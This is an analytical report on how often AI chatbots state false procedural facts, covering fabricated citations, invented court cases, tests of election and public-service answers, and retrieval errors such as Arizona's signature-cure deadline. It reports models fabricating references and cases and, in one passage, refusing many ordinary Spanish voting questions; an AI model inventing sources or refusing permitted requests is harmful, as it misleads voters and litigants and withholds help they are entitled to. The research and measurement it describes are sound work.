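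Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, with rates ranging from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. But Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 therefore produced fewer false references overall, but a reference from Sonnet 4.5 deserves slightly more trust.

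That applies only to whether the paper exists. Three models found real papers about equally often but differed greatly in how well they described those papers.

| Model | Verifiable references, share of responses | Authors correct, share of verifiable references | Everything correct, share of responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
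| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Typically, a model got the first author right and made up the others. The models were much more accurate on years. The year was correct in 95.8% of verifiable references, but in only 65.0% of references where the paper was real and none of the identifying numbers led to it. So the models got the year wrong more often when they could identify a paper only in part.

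Other numbers in references are less reliable. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), earlier studies found errors in volume and page numbers across all models. It also cites a finding that models are more accurate when citing works that other papers cite often, as one would expect if models mainly reproduce what they have seen often.

This is weaker support for the theorem than it may seem. Kalai and Vempala themselves argued that there is no statistical need to invent references, because most publications appear in several places, such as indexes, CVs and other papers' reference lists. They suggested that models may lack the capacity to store them all. If so, a model could also get a deadline wrong even after seeing it several times.

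Rates from different studies are hard to compare, even for closely related models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini hallucinated 11.4% of its references, the lowest rate among ten models. In *GhostCite* (2026), the larger GPT-5 had a rate of 50.9%, and rates across the 13 models ranged from 14.2% to 94.9%. The two studies set different tasks. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, *GhostCite* requested lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. A model that has to fill a list may run out of papers it can recall. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer references than most of the other models for the same prompts, which may have kept its rate down.

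Models have improved, but their references still need checking. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got 31.8% entirely right, compared with 55.4% and 14.9% for all 26 models. Some of that gap comes from the choice of models, since the full set included several small ones. These rates don't show that models have got worse since 2023, when Walters and Wilder found a fabrication rate of 18% for GPT-4, because the tasks were different and 50 of the 69 passages in the newer test originally contained a fabricated reference. That test ended in July 2026, so it leaves out the newest models.

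### Invented cases in court

The best-known invented references come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit about an injury on a flight. The airline argued that Roberto Mata had missed the deadline to sue. His lawyers cited court decisions that supported a longer time limit, but ChatGPT had invented them. Avianca's lawyers looked up the decisions, couldn't find them, and told the judge, who fined Mata's lawyers $5,000 in June 2023.

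eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) identifies an earlier such ruling, eight days before *Mata*, in which a person without a lawyer had filed several fake citations. Both rulings are in a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which had 149 cases in June 2025. By late December it had 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported the latest count, 2,334, on 23 November 2026.

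Quarterly case counts have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to the date of the article. He mainly credits better models and tools. But some of the decline may reflect a delay in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, about 230 more than the database contained in late December 2025. If recent cases take as long to reach him, the counts for the latest quarters will rise too.

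Charlotin explains on the database's website that the count covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It is not an error rate, because it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and doesn't account for the number of filings written with AI. That number may have grown a great deal while the number of cases fell. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

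### Why citations are an imperfect guide to deadlines

A reference is much harder to guess than a deadline. A guessed combination of title, names, journal and year will almost never match a real paper, while a guess of "30 days" will often be right. Error rates for references therefore probably overstate how often models get deadlines wrong for common procedures. They could understate it for a small office whose rules appear on a single web page, since most papers appear in more places. Invented references show that models make up specific details, but they can't replace a direct test on deadlines.

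Courts are also unusually good at catching false citations, because a citation identifies the source to check and the opposing side has a reason to check it. Parties check judges' opinions too. In July 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion after the defendant pointed out errors in it that came from AI.

In scientific publishing, no opposing side checks the references, and most invented ones get through. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in four large collections of papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). Typing errors and obscure sources had always made some references impossible to match, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models became common. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. By August of that year, hallucinated references made up between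 0.2% and 1.9% of all references, depending on the collection. These rates are far below those in laboratory tests, partly because authors still find many references themselves and remove some of the false ones.

Existing checks missed most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint repository, passed its moderation. They also traced preprints from a biology repository to the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Apparently very few people looked these references up, although anyone could have.

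Often nobody else can check a deadline that a chatbot gives someone. Only that person sees the answer, which usually lacks a case name or page number that would prompt a search. If the person files late because of it, the court sees only the date, not the source of the mistake, and if the person gives up, the court sees nothing. Charlotin's database includes some invented rules, but only because people put them in writing. In a Canadian case over an intimate image, for example, one party quoted a made-up version of a section of a statute, and the tribunal compared it with the real one.

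Zhao and colleagues' method could still help. A court could compare the share of late appeals before and after chatbots became common, without knowing who had used one. The court would have to account for other changes, such as more people appealing without a lawyer. The comparison would also detect only false deadlines that fell after the real ones.

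## How often AI answers about voting and public services are wrong

Researchers who directly test AI answers to procedural questions mostly ask about elections. Voting suits these tests because officials publish the rules, so graders can look up the right answer. In 2026 one American group found no factual errors, while others found them in between an eighth and more than a third of answers. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

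### Six models, ten states and two languages

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the most detailed test, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, ran in June 2026. The researchers asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. The models could search the web.

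Fifteen of the 20 were questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as whether someone else can return your ballot or what happens if you forget your ID. Seven of these were much the same for every state, and eight covered a state's own rules or recent changes to them. The other five were leading questions that introduced false or misleading claims about fraud or security.

For each ordinary question, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer, including deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes. A language model then flagged possible problems in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts assigned the codes.

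| Code | What it covers | Share of English answers |
|---|---|---:|
| Accurate and complete | A current, correct answer with everything the question calls for | 71% |
| Incomplete or ambiguous | The core is right, but a voter who follows it could run into trouble, such as a missed deadline | 16% |
| Outdated | Dates from an earlier election, or a law that has since changed | 6% |
| Wrong | Contradicts the official rule, treats a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a requirement | 6% |

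These codes nearly match the distinction between incomplete, outdated and invented answers. But "wrong" also covers answers that garbled a real rule, so the 6% doesn't measure how often models invented one.

About 260 of the 900 English answers (29%) were inadequate. De la Fuente and colleagues count only the outdated and wrong ones, about 12% of all answers, as able to seriously mislead voters. That cut-off is debatable. By the study's own definition, an incomplete answer can lead to a rejected ballot, which suggests a figure closer to 29%. But some of the false statements had little to do with the voter's question, so not all of the 12% would have caused someone to lose their vote.

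The models differed widely. They were the versions that each company offered by default to people who don't pay.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 |

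Each English score is based on 150 answers, and the researchers asked each question only once. With that sample size, chance could move a score of 65% by seven or eight points in either direction. The order of the bottom four therefore means little, but the gap between them and GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance.

Differences between states suggest where the errors come from. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right, and the best and worst models were only 23 points apart. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that Arizona's current rules were hard for any model to find, while in the other two states the rules were complicated and only the better models got them right. That seems reasonable, since a model that scores 87% must have had access to the information.

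The researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so 29% is not an estimate for the whole country. Voters in a state whose rules have not changed in a decade would probably get better answers.

### What the wrong answers got wrong

Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 election as 4 November instead of 3 November, so anyone who relied on it would have gone to vote a day late. Several models suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, but some states restrict this and can prosecute people who break the rule.

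Many of the outdated answers overstated what the law requires. Until 2024, an absentee ballot witness in Minnesota had to be a notary or a registered voter in the state. Now any adult US citizen can be a witness, but models often still gave the old rule. Six models each answered the question about absentee documents in two languages, and 7 of those 12 answers were outdated or wrong. A student away from home whose flatmates vote in other states could read the old rule and conclude that she has no eligible witness.

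Every model gave an outdated answer in at least one language about Pennsylvania mail ballots with a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope. According to these answers, officials could reject a ballot for this reason alone, but a court had ruled in 2025 that they could not. The mistake does little harm to voters who haven't mailed their ballots yet, because they will take care to write the date. It matters more to a voter who has already mailed an undated ballot and now believes the vote is lost.

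DeepSeek relied on old information most often. A fifth of its English answers were outdated, and 36 of its answers treated 2025 as the current election year. Nearly every model also gave other outdated rules. All but Gemini, for example, gave an outdated deadline for correcting signatures in Arizona.

### A rule the models gave only when asked

Utah's mail ballots have a field for four digits of an identification number. State law requires the digits, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the voter's signature instead. When the researchers asked specifically about the ID number, 10 of 12 AI answers mentioned this fallback. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the fallback.

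The models may have had the rule available and left it out, or they may have searched the web and not found it. A question about the ID number probably leads to a page about that number, while "Can I vote by mail in Utah?" leads to a general guide. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that asks for one fact at a time would make the models look too accurate, because people often don't know which special rule applies to them and so ask the broad question.

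The example also shows why counting omissions is a crude way to measure harm. The 27 answers that omitted the digits probably did little damage, because voters would see the field on the ballot, and a ballot without the digits could still count. The five that mentioned the requirement but not that fallback were riskier, because they could convince someone who had already posted an incomplete ballot that it was void.

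### Why Spanish answers were worse

In Spanish, 55% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from incomplete or ambiguous answers. The rest came from outdated or wrong answers, which made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so length doesn't explain the omissions.

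The gap between English and Spanish answers was widest on some of the simplest questions. When asked in Spanish whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the models answered fully only 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less than in English. Minnesota's overall score fell from 77% in English to 50% in Spanish. Literal translation caused some of the problems. For example, it blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office, which could send a voter to the wrong building.

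The effect varied by model, and GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points. A system asked in Spanish could therefore reach the necessary information. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that developers separately test how complete answers are in other languages.

### Why 91% and 71% are not on the same scale

The models rejected the false or misleading claim in leading questions 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. One such question implied that an FBI investigation in an Arizona county had confirmed fraud in 2020. The score for ordinary questions was lower, at 71%, but the two tests had different pass marks, so the gap is only weak evidence that chatbots are better at resisting political falsehoods than at explaining how to vote.

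An answer to a leading question passed if it rejected the central claim, even if it gave no source, left out important context or got a minor figure wrong. An answer about procedure had to be correct, current and complete. If procedural answers had also needed only a correct main point, about 88% would have passed, almost the same as the 91% for leading questions.

The models endorsed the false claim in only 4 of 300 English answers to leading questions, and most of the other failures were vague, while 12% of the procedural answers were outdated or wrong. Models therefore do much worse on procedure when measured by how often they tell a reader something false, but about equally well when measured by how often they get the main point right. This comparison is rough because a language model graded the answers to leading questions, and analysts checked only 5% of them, or about 30. The grading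 model also flagged invented figures and local inaccuracies, but nobody checked those flags.

The leading questions were also easier in that the models could draw on years of work by journalists refuting the best-known claims about the 2020 election. The models did less well on broader worries about voting machines or third parties collecting ballots, where it isn't always clear what a model should reject. One question cited a real case of illegal ballot collection in a North Carolina district in 2018 and asked why the state still allowed voting by mail.

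These results don't show how false deadlines compare with invented opinions. The leading questions tested whether a model would accept a user's false factual claim, not how often it would give a baseless judgement unprompted.

### A test that found no errors

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews. In September and October 2025, researchers asked how to register to vote in six states and when each state's primary and general elections were. They found factual errors in 15 of Google's 216 answers (6.9%) and 23 of ChatGPT's 281 (8.2%). In January and February 2026, they collected another 402 answers and found no errors.

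The later round covered only three of the six states and added questions about voting by mail, polling places, candidates and how officials count the results, so the two rounds are not directly comparable. But it also repeated the three original questions, so the drop to zero probably reflects some real improvement. Comparing only the answers to those questions in those three states would show how much.

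Google also began to replace its written summaries for election questions with a bare list of links partway through the second round, around 2 February. All 79 answers that the researchers collected from one signed-in Google account took this form, and so did many others. A list of links can't give a false deadline, so these answers were in effect abstentions, but they still count towards the 0%.

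At most 323 of the 402 answers therefore contained any text that could be wrong. If the true error rate had been 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 323 independent answers would have been

$$0.99^{323} \approx 0.04$$

So a rate well above 1% is unlikely for these questions. The real uncertainty is greater, though, because fewer answers contained text and many were to the same question, repeated.

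States United graded completeness separately, and those results were poor. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. A list of candidates isn't a procedural fact, and the field in Arizona was still changing, so we can infer little about deadlines from this result. But it shows how an answer can mislead without containing a false statement. Under ISD's coding, such an omission could have kept an answer out of the top category.

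The researchers also recorded whether each answer mentioned the state's official election website. ChatGPT mentioned it 88.2% of the time when they asked for the nearest polling place, which it couldn't determine without an address, and 33.6% of the time for all other questions. ChatGPT could evidently refer people to the responsible office, but it mostly did so when it couldn't answer the question itself.

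### Questions that people really type

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents interim results from a project by Innovating for the Public Good, a group Gardner founded. By late October, the consultancy Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers from seven products. Most of the questions concerned candidates in close races, and some were about how to vote. The project takes its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which avoids a problem a Google spokesperson raised with an earlier test of AI Overviews, that its questions didn't resemble real searches.

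In a sample of October's answers to voting questions, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. If all of the 5.9% were also among the 13.9%, more than half of the faulty answers contained mistakes that probably wouldn't have stopped anyone from voting. The two groups may not overlap completely, though, because an answer can also mislead by leaving out a step.

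Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error. Answers about voting therefore seem to have been wrong more often than the rest. That would support the premise that models often state false procedural facts, although "outdated or inaccurate" may be a looser standard than "clear factual error".

Error rates varied widely by product. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. ISD, using different questions and graders, also found that ChatGPT's model did much better than Claude's, so the difference between those two probably isn't an accident of one test. It may not hold for later models.

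Gardner found a different fault in Spanish from the one ISD found. The products refused, returned an error message or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal at least shows voters that something is missing, which an incomplete answer does not.

### Scotland and earlier American tests

The British think tank Demos tested AI services on the 2026 Scottish election. According to the newsletter article *Voters are using AI to fact check*, the services answered 34% of Demos's questions about three real constituencies with misinformation. The errors included invented scandals, wrong election dates, and false claims that voters needed ID at the polling station.

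The ID error resembles Google's 20-day deadline in California. Voters in Scotland need photo ID for UK Parliament elections but not for Scottish Parliament elections, so the models may well have applied a real rule to the wrong election. The 34% combines false dates and rules with invented scandals, which aren't procedural errors, so it can't serve as an error rate for procedure alone.

An American test gave worse results. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) describes a workshop at which more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models. The experts rated 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, VOA reported. None of the models gave the correct answer that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls.

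### Why the results range from 0% to 51%

| Study | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AI Democracy Projects, 2024 | 26 questions from officials and experts | Inaccurate | 51% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates in six states | Any verifiable error | 7–8% |
| States United, early 2026 | A longer list in three states | Any verifiable error | 0% |
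| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 15 voter questions in each of ten states | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| The same answers | The same questions | Outdated, wrong or incomplete | 29% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Voting questions from autocomplete | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |

Error rates have fallen since 2024 partly because models have improved, but that doesn't explain why the studies from 2026 disagree. Question difficulty probably matters most. Suppose a model gets 2% of easy questions wrong, such as the date of a general election, and 40% of hard ones, such as what happens to a ballot cast at the wrong polling place. Its error rate would be 5.8% on a test where one question in ten is hard, and 21% on a test where half are. States United asked mostly easy questions. More than half of ISD's ordinary questions were about a state's own rules or recent changes,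 and the researchers had picked the states partly because of such changes.

The right mix of questions would be the one voters ask. Autocomplete suggestions come closer to this than a list by experts, but they are short search phrases, while chatbot users may describe a whole situation and then ask follow-up questions.

Reported error rates can also depend heavily on what counts as an error. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. Because the larger figure combines factual errors with other faults, it is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a filing date is right.

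Researchers also reach the models in different ways. ISD sent its questions to five of the six models through developer interfaces, which connect a program directly to a model and bypass the app that most people use. Companies have long objected to this. Meta argued in 2024 that its public chatbot would have given more accurate answers than the model the researchers had tested. Apps can also show information outside the model's answer, which a grader who sees only the model's text would miss. States United points out that Claude's app displays a banner for TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that from the autumn ChatGPT would show American users voting information from Democracy Works, which runs TurboVote.

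The objection has limits, because Muse Spark, the only model that ISD tested through its public chatbot, had the lowest score. A banner also helps only people who notice it and click, and those who think they already have the answer have little reason to click.

The studies don't compare chatbot answers with what people would otherwise have found. A voter without a chatbot might use an ordinary search engine, ask a neighbour or read an old leaflet, and all of these can be wrong too. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* includes such a comparison for British voters, in which people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. But the institute looked at knowledge of political issues, not at whether voters could name the right deadline, and someone who is well informed about policy can still get a voting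 date wrong.

Two studies of AI answers to voting questions in 2026 found that 12% and 13.9% of the answers were outdated or wrong. The studies used different questions, products and graders, so the closeness of the two figures is partly luck. They are still the best available estimates of how often a model gives a voter a false procedural fact, and they are high enough to matter if voters act on the answers.

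### Public services beyond elections

Elections may be one of the easier cases for AI models, because official guides, voter groups and journalists provide material that a model can learn from or look up. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that less visible civic processes don't get this coverage, so models may handle them worse.

The Open Data Institute's February 2026 benchmark, *CitizenQuery-UK*, contains 22,066 questions of the kind that people in the UK might ask about government services. The institute used it to test 11 models. Its graders score each claim in an answer separately, which shows more precisely where a model goes wrong, but these scores can hide the most important error. For example, an answer about a benefit that makes ten claims and gets only the deadline wrong is 90% accurate, but a claimant who follows it still applies too late.

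The models rarely declined to answer, even though for a benefit claim or a tax return it is usually easy to name the responsible office instead.

The benchmark is large, but a language model generated its reference answers, whereas ISD's researchers wrote theirs from official sources. If a reference answer leaves out an exception, a chatbot that also omits it passes, and one that mentions it may lose marks. People could check a random sample of the reference answers against the official rules, starting with those that contain a date or an income limit. The share of faulty answers would then show how far to trust small differences between models.

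## What looking up sources fixes and what it leaves wrong

All six models in the ISD election test could search the web, yet about 12% of their English answers to ordinary questions were outdated or wrong. A system that looks up sources has to decide whether to search, then find pages, choose passages, write the answer and cite its sources. A wrong deadline can enter at any of these stages.

### Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature

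Arizonans who vote early sign the ballot envelope, and the county compares that signature with the one in their registration record. If the two don't match, the county tries to contact the voter, who can then confirm the signature, which is called curing the ballot. The Arizona Legislature's statute *16-550. Receipt of voter's ballot; cure period; tracking system* requires officials to reject a ballot if they can't verify the signature and the voter doesn't cure it in time.

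Before 2024, the deadline for Arizona voters was the fifth business day after any election that included a federal office, such as a seat in Congress. In February 2024, the Legislature changed the deadline to the fifth calendar day for such elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The change was part of a larger deal on election dates, and Votebeat (2024) reported that making parts of the deal temporary was key to winning votes for it.

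The 2026 general election fell on Tuesday 3 November. Counting from the next day, the two rules work out as follows.

| Rule | Wed 4 | Thu 5 | Fri 6 | Sat 7 | Sun 8 | Mon 9 | Tue 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five calendar days (in force) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** | | |
| Five business days (old rule) | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – | 4 | **5** |

The last day to respond was Sunday 8 November, the date also given in the ACLU of Arizona's *Voting Rights and Elections*. The old rule gives Tuesday 10 November. A voter who trusted the old rule and responded on that Monday or Tuesday would have lost their vote, though the county's message may have given some voters the right date.

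The old rule is also harder to apply because business days exclude public holidays. The 2022 election was on 8 November, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *Ballot Curing in Arizona* (2022) gave 16 November as the last day. Veterans Day fell on the Friday in between, which pushed the deadline to eight days after the election.

### How the old date survives a search

In June 2026, five of the six models gave the old rule in at least one language. One possible cause is that a model didn't search. De la Fuente and colleagues found that only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. They think the models probably hadn't looked anything up for these answers.

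Missing searches may also explain part of the gap between English and Spanish. About 3% of English answers to leading questions had no links, compared with one in six Spanish answers. If the same shares held for ordinary questions, answers with links would have been complete about 72% of the time in English and 64% in Spanish. Missing searches would then account for about half of the 16-point gap. This estimate is rough because models may have searched more or less often for ordinary questions.

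The next stage is finding pages, which Arizona's official pages make hard. The codified statute on the legislature's website still gives the deadline as the fifth business day. The 2024 law overrides that deadline for three years without changing the statute's text, and the exception is in section 22 of a long bill. A system that correctly copies the deadline from the statute will therefore give the wrong date for 2026.

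Looking for a newer official page may not help. A 2026 Senate fact sheet from the Arizona Legislature also describes the fifth business day as the rule in the statute. A bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives mentions a "ballot signature curing deadline" of seven calendar days for general elections with a federal office. That figure seems to be the time for processing provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility. *Eyes on the Ballot Box* (Wilson and Saquella, 2026) explains that the new law cut that period from ten days to seven. By coincidence, seven calendar days after 3 November is also 10 November. A model that compared the summary with the statute could conclude that two official sources agreed on the date.

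Unofficial pages repeat the old rule too. The FOX 10 article was correct in 2022 and is still online. Bureauify's guide marks its county source as "last checked 2026-06-26" but still gives five business days. It does tell readers to confirm the deadline with the county.

The correct rule was available, however. Votebeat's *Arizona primary to move up 2 weeks under bipartisan legislation* (2026) explained in February 2026 that voters had five calendar days and that the limit would change to five business days in 2027. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Voters Have Until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, July 26, to Cure* (2026) applied the rule to the July primary. That notice addressed people who had already voted early, so it probably appeared after ISD's test in mid-June.

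At most seven of the five models' ten answers were outdated or wrong. At least three avoided the error, either because the model found the current rule or left the deadline out. This fits the researchers' view that the models all had little current information that was easy to find.

Looking up sources worked better for a more prominent change. The law that Votebeat described also moved the 2026 primary from 4 August to 21 July, with only about five months' notice, and a change to election day gets far more coverage than a change to the signature deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues mention only one model, Muse Spark, that still gave the August date. The comparison is loose because not every question called for the primary date.

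### Passages without their conditions

A retrieval system usually splits long pages into passages and gives the model only those that seem relevant. This can separate a deadline from the condition attached to it. Arizona's temporary law lets voters fix a mismatched signature until the fifth calendar day after an election with a federal office, or the third business day after any other election. A voter who forgot to sign the envelope must add the signature by 7 p.m. on election day. If the model retrieves only the passage about mismatched signatures, a voter with a missing signature could come away believing they had five more days.

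The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes one way to reduce this problem. GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot the department builds for the British government, splits pages at their headings and gives the model each passage with the headings above it and a description of the page. That helps when the condition is in a heading, but not when it is in another law.

Even with the right passages, the model may write a wrong answer by combining two that apply to different cases or by miscounting the days. To turn "the fifth calendar day after the election" into a date, it also needs the right election day, which Muse Spark twice wrongly gave as 4 November. Anyone who counted five days from there would get Monday 9 November, one day late.

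### What the links show

Citations let readers check an answer, but the number of citations is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In ISD's test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the two most accurate models in English. On ordinary questions in English and Spanish, GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources, 867 across 300 answers (about three per answer), and Gemini cited the most, 2,648 (about nine per answer).

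The type of source didn't correlate with accuracy either. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38% of Gemini's. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, since a capable model might do well with almost any mix of sources. But de la Fuente and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single model, Muse Spark, which was inaccurate about as often when it cited social media as when it didn't.

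A link can also fail to support the answer it accompanies. States United describes a study commissioned by the New York Times in early 2026, which found that in 37% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, the cited sources did not support what Google's AI Overviews stated. States United calls these error rates, but many of the unsupported answers must have been right, because Oumi's tests for the newspaper found far fewer wrong answers than unsupported ones. The questions were general, not about voting.

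When an answer is unsupported, a reader who clicks the citation won't find the claim on the page and so has a reason to keep looking. The Arizona error is harder to notice because the statute page matches the chatbot's answer, and both are wrong for 2026. A test that checks only whether the cited page supports the answer would catch the first error but miss the second, so a test for procedural facts also has to check that the cited rule applies on the relevant date.

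Google removed the writing stage for election questions by switching to a bare list of links. According to States United, the average number of links per response rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Readers have to choose among the pages themselves, so an Arizonan with a mismatched signature could make the same mistake as the models by reading only the statute.

### A chatbot that uses only official guidance

GOV.UK Chat avoids some of these problems because it answers only from guidance on the government's website. It filters pages by details such as page type and ranks current and authoritative ones first. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot is supposed to give a partial answer and point to the most relevant page.

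The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots over 18 months, which it describes in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a trial version of the GOV.UK app. Reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the first pilot and assessed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the second.

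The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of the question. The 10% graded inaccurate in the latest benchmark therefore includes omissions as well as false statements, so it does not measure how often the chatbot gives a wrong deadline. The 29% of ISD's English answers that were outdated, wrong or incomplete is a similar mix.

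GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and better underlying models, so retrieval alone can't explain it. At the start, about a quarter of the answers failed the standard even with official guidance to draw on, which suggests that good sources are only part of the solution.

The chatbot also leaves some questions unanswered. In the first pilot, people sometimes phrased questions in ways it couldn't answer with confidence, so GDS let it ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 out of 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. For someone facing a deadline, an inaccurate answer is probably more dangerous than no answer, and GDS also prefers a partial answer or none to a misleading one.

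A public release followed, with a soft launch in March 2026 and an official launch in May. According to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, the app had 563,000 registered users, but they had to opt in to the chatbot. Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries* reports GDS figures of more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions since the soft launch, with strong demand for answers about tax.

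The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, tried the released version in May and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). One of its questions was whether somebody with £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors could still make a return necessary.

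It did worse on a question about giving a house to a sister. It answered that no capital gains tax would arise, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. The answer alone doesn't show whether the system missed the relevant guidance or found it and left it out.

LITRG also asked whether a person with a pension of £33,000 had to pay back a winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a clear "No". But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, and LITRG hadn't specified whether the person had any other income. Further down, the chatbot told the person to check whether their income was over the threshold, but LITRG is concerned that people may read only the first line.

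LITRG suspected from its questions that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but noted that its sample was much smaller than GDS's and covered only tax. The examples are too few to give an error rate, but they show that limiting a system to official guidance doesn't give it facts about the user. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) listed helping users ask a first question as the next improvement. If that prompts people to give more detail, such as their total income, it could also improve the answers.

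### A maintained list of deadlines

A system can take a rule from a maintained database instead of searching the web for it. By 20 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works' data on registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements. Democracy Works compiles the data with state and local election officials and monitors changes during the election period. ChatGPT's responses include links to official sources.

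For Arizona, such a database could store "8 November 2026" as the last day to cure a mismatched signature, along with the election it applies to, so the model wouldn't need to find section 22 or count days. OpenAI's description doesn't mention signature deadlines, so ChatGPT may not get this one from the feed. The entry would also need an expiry date, because the period changes to five business days in 2027. According to Votebeat, Jen Marson, who represents Arizona's counties, expects lawmakers will have to revisit the period before the 2028 election.

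A feed can replace the search for pages and passages, but the system still has to recognise when a question needs the feed and match the user to the right entry. A voter who writes "there's a problem with my signature" may have signed in the wrong style or not signed at all, and the deadlines for these two problems differ by days. The model also has to report the entry without adding anything false.

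Coverage is a larger limit. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that partnerships of this kind give priority to major national elections and don't adequately cover primaries, local elections and off-year votes. They ran their test before the feed went live, so ChatGPT's results don't reflect the feed's effect. Beyond elections, somebody would have to maintain similar data for every court, benefit office and licensing body. That data could need a lot of detail. As California's 20-day appeal period shows, an entry for "time to appeal an arbitration order" would need separate deadlines for different kinds of lawsuit.

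Official data can also be wrong. On 28 October 2026, Arizona's Citizens Clean Elections Commission texted voters that early voting would end on Thursday 29 October, when it actually ended on Friday. *Clean Elections Commission Gives Voters Wrong Deadline for Early Voting* (Rossmann, 2026) reports that the commission took nearly two hours to send a correction. A feed that had copied the first message would have discouraged people from voting on the last day. But a single correction to a shared feed can reach every later answer, while old web pages can stay online for years.

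### Whether better retrieval will solve the problem

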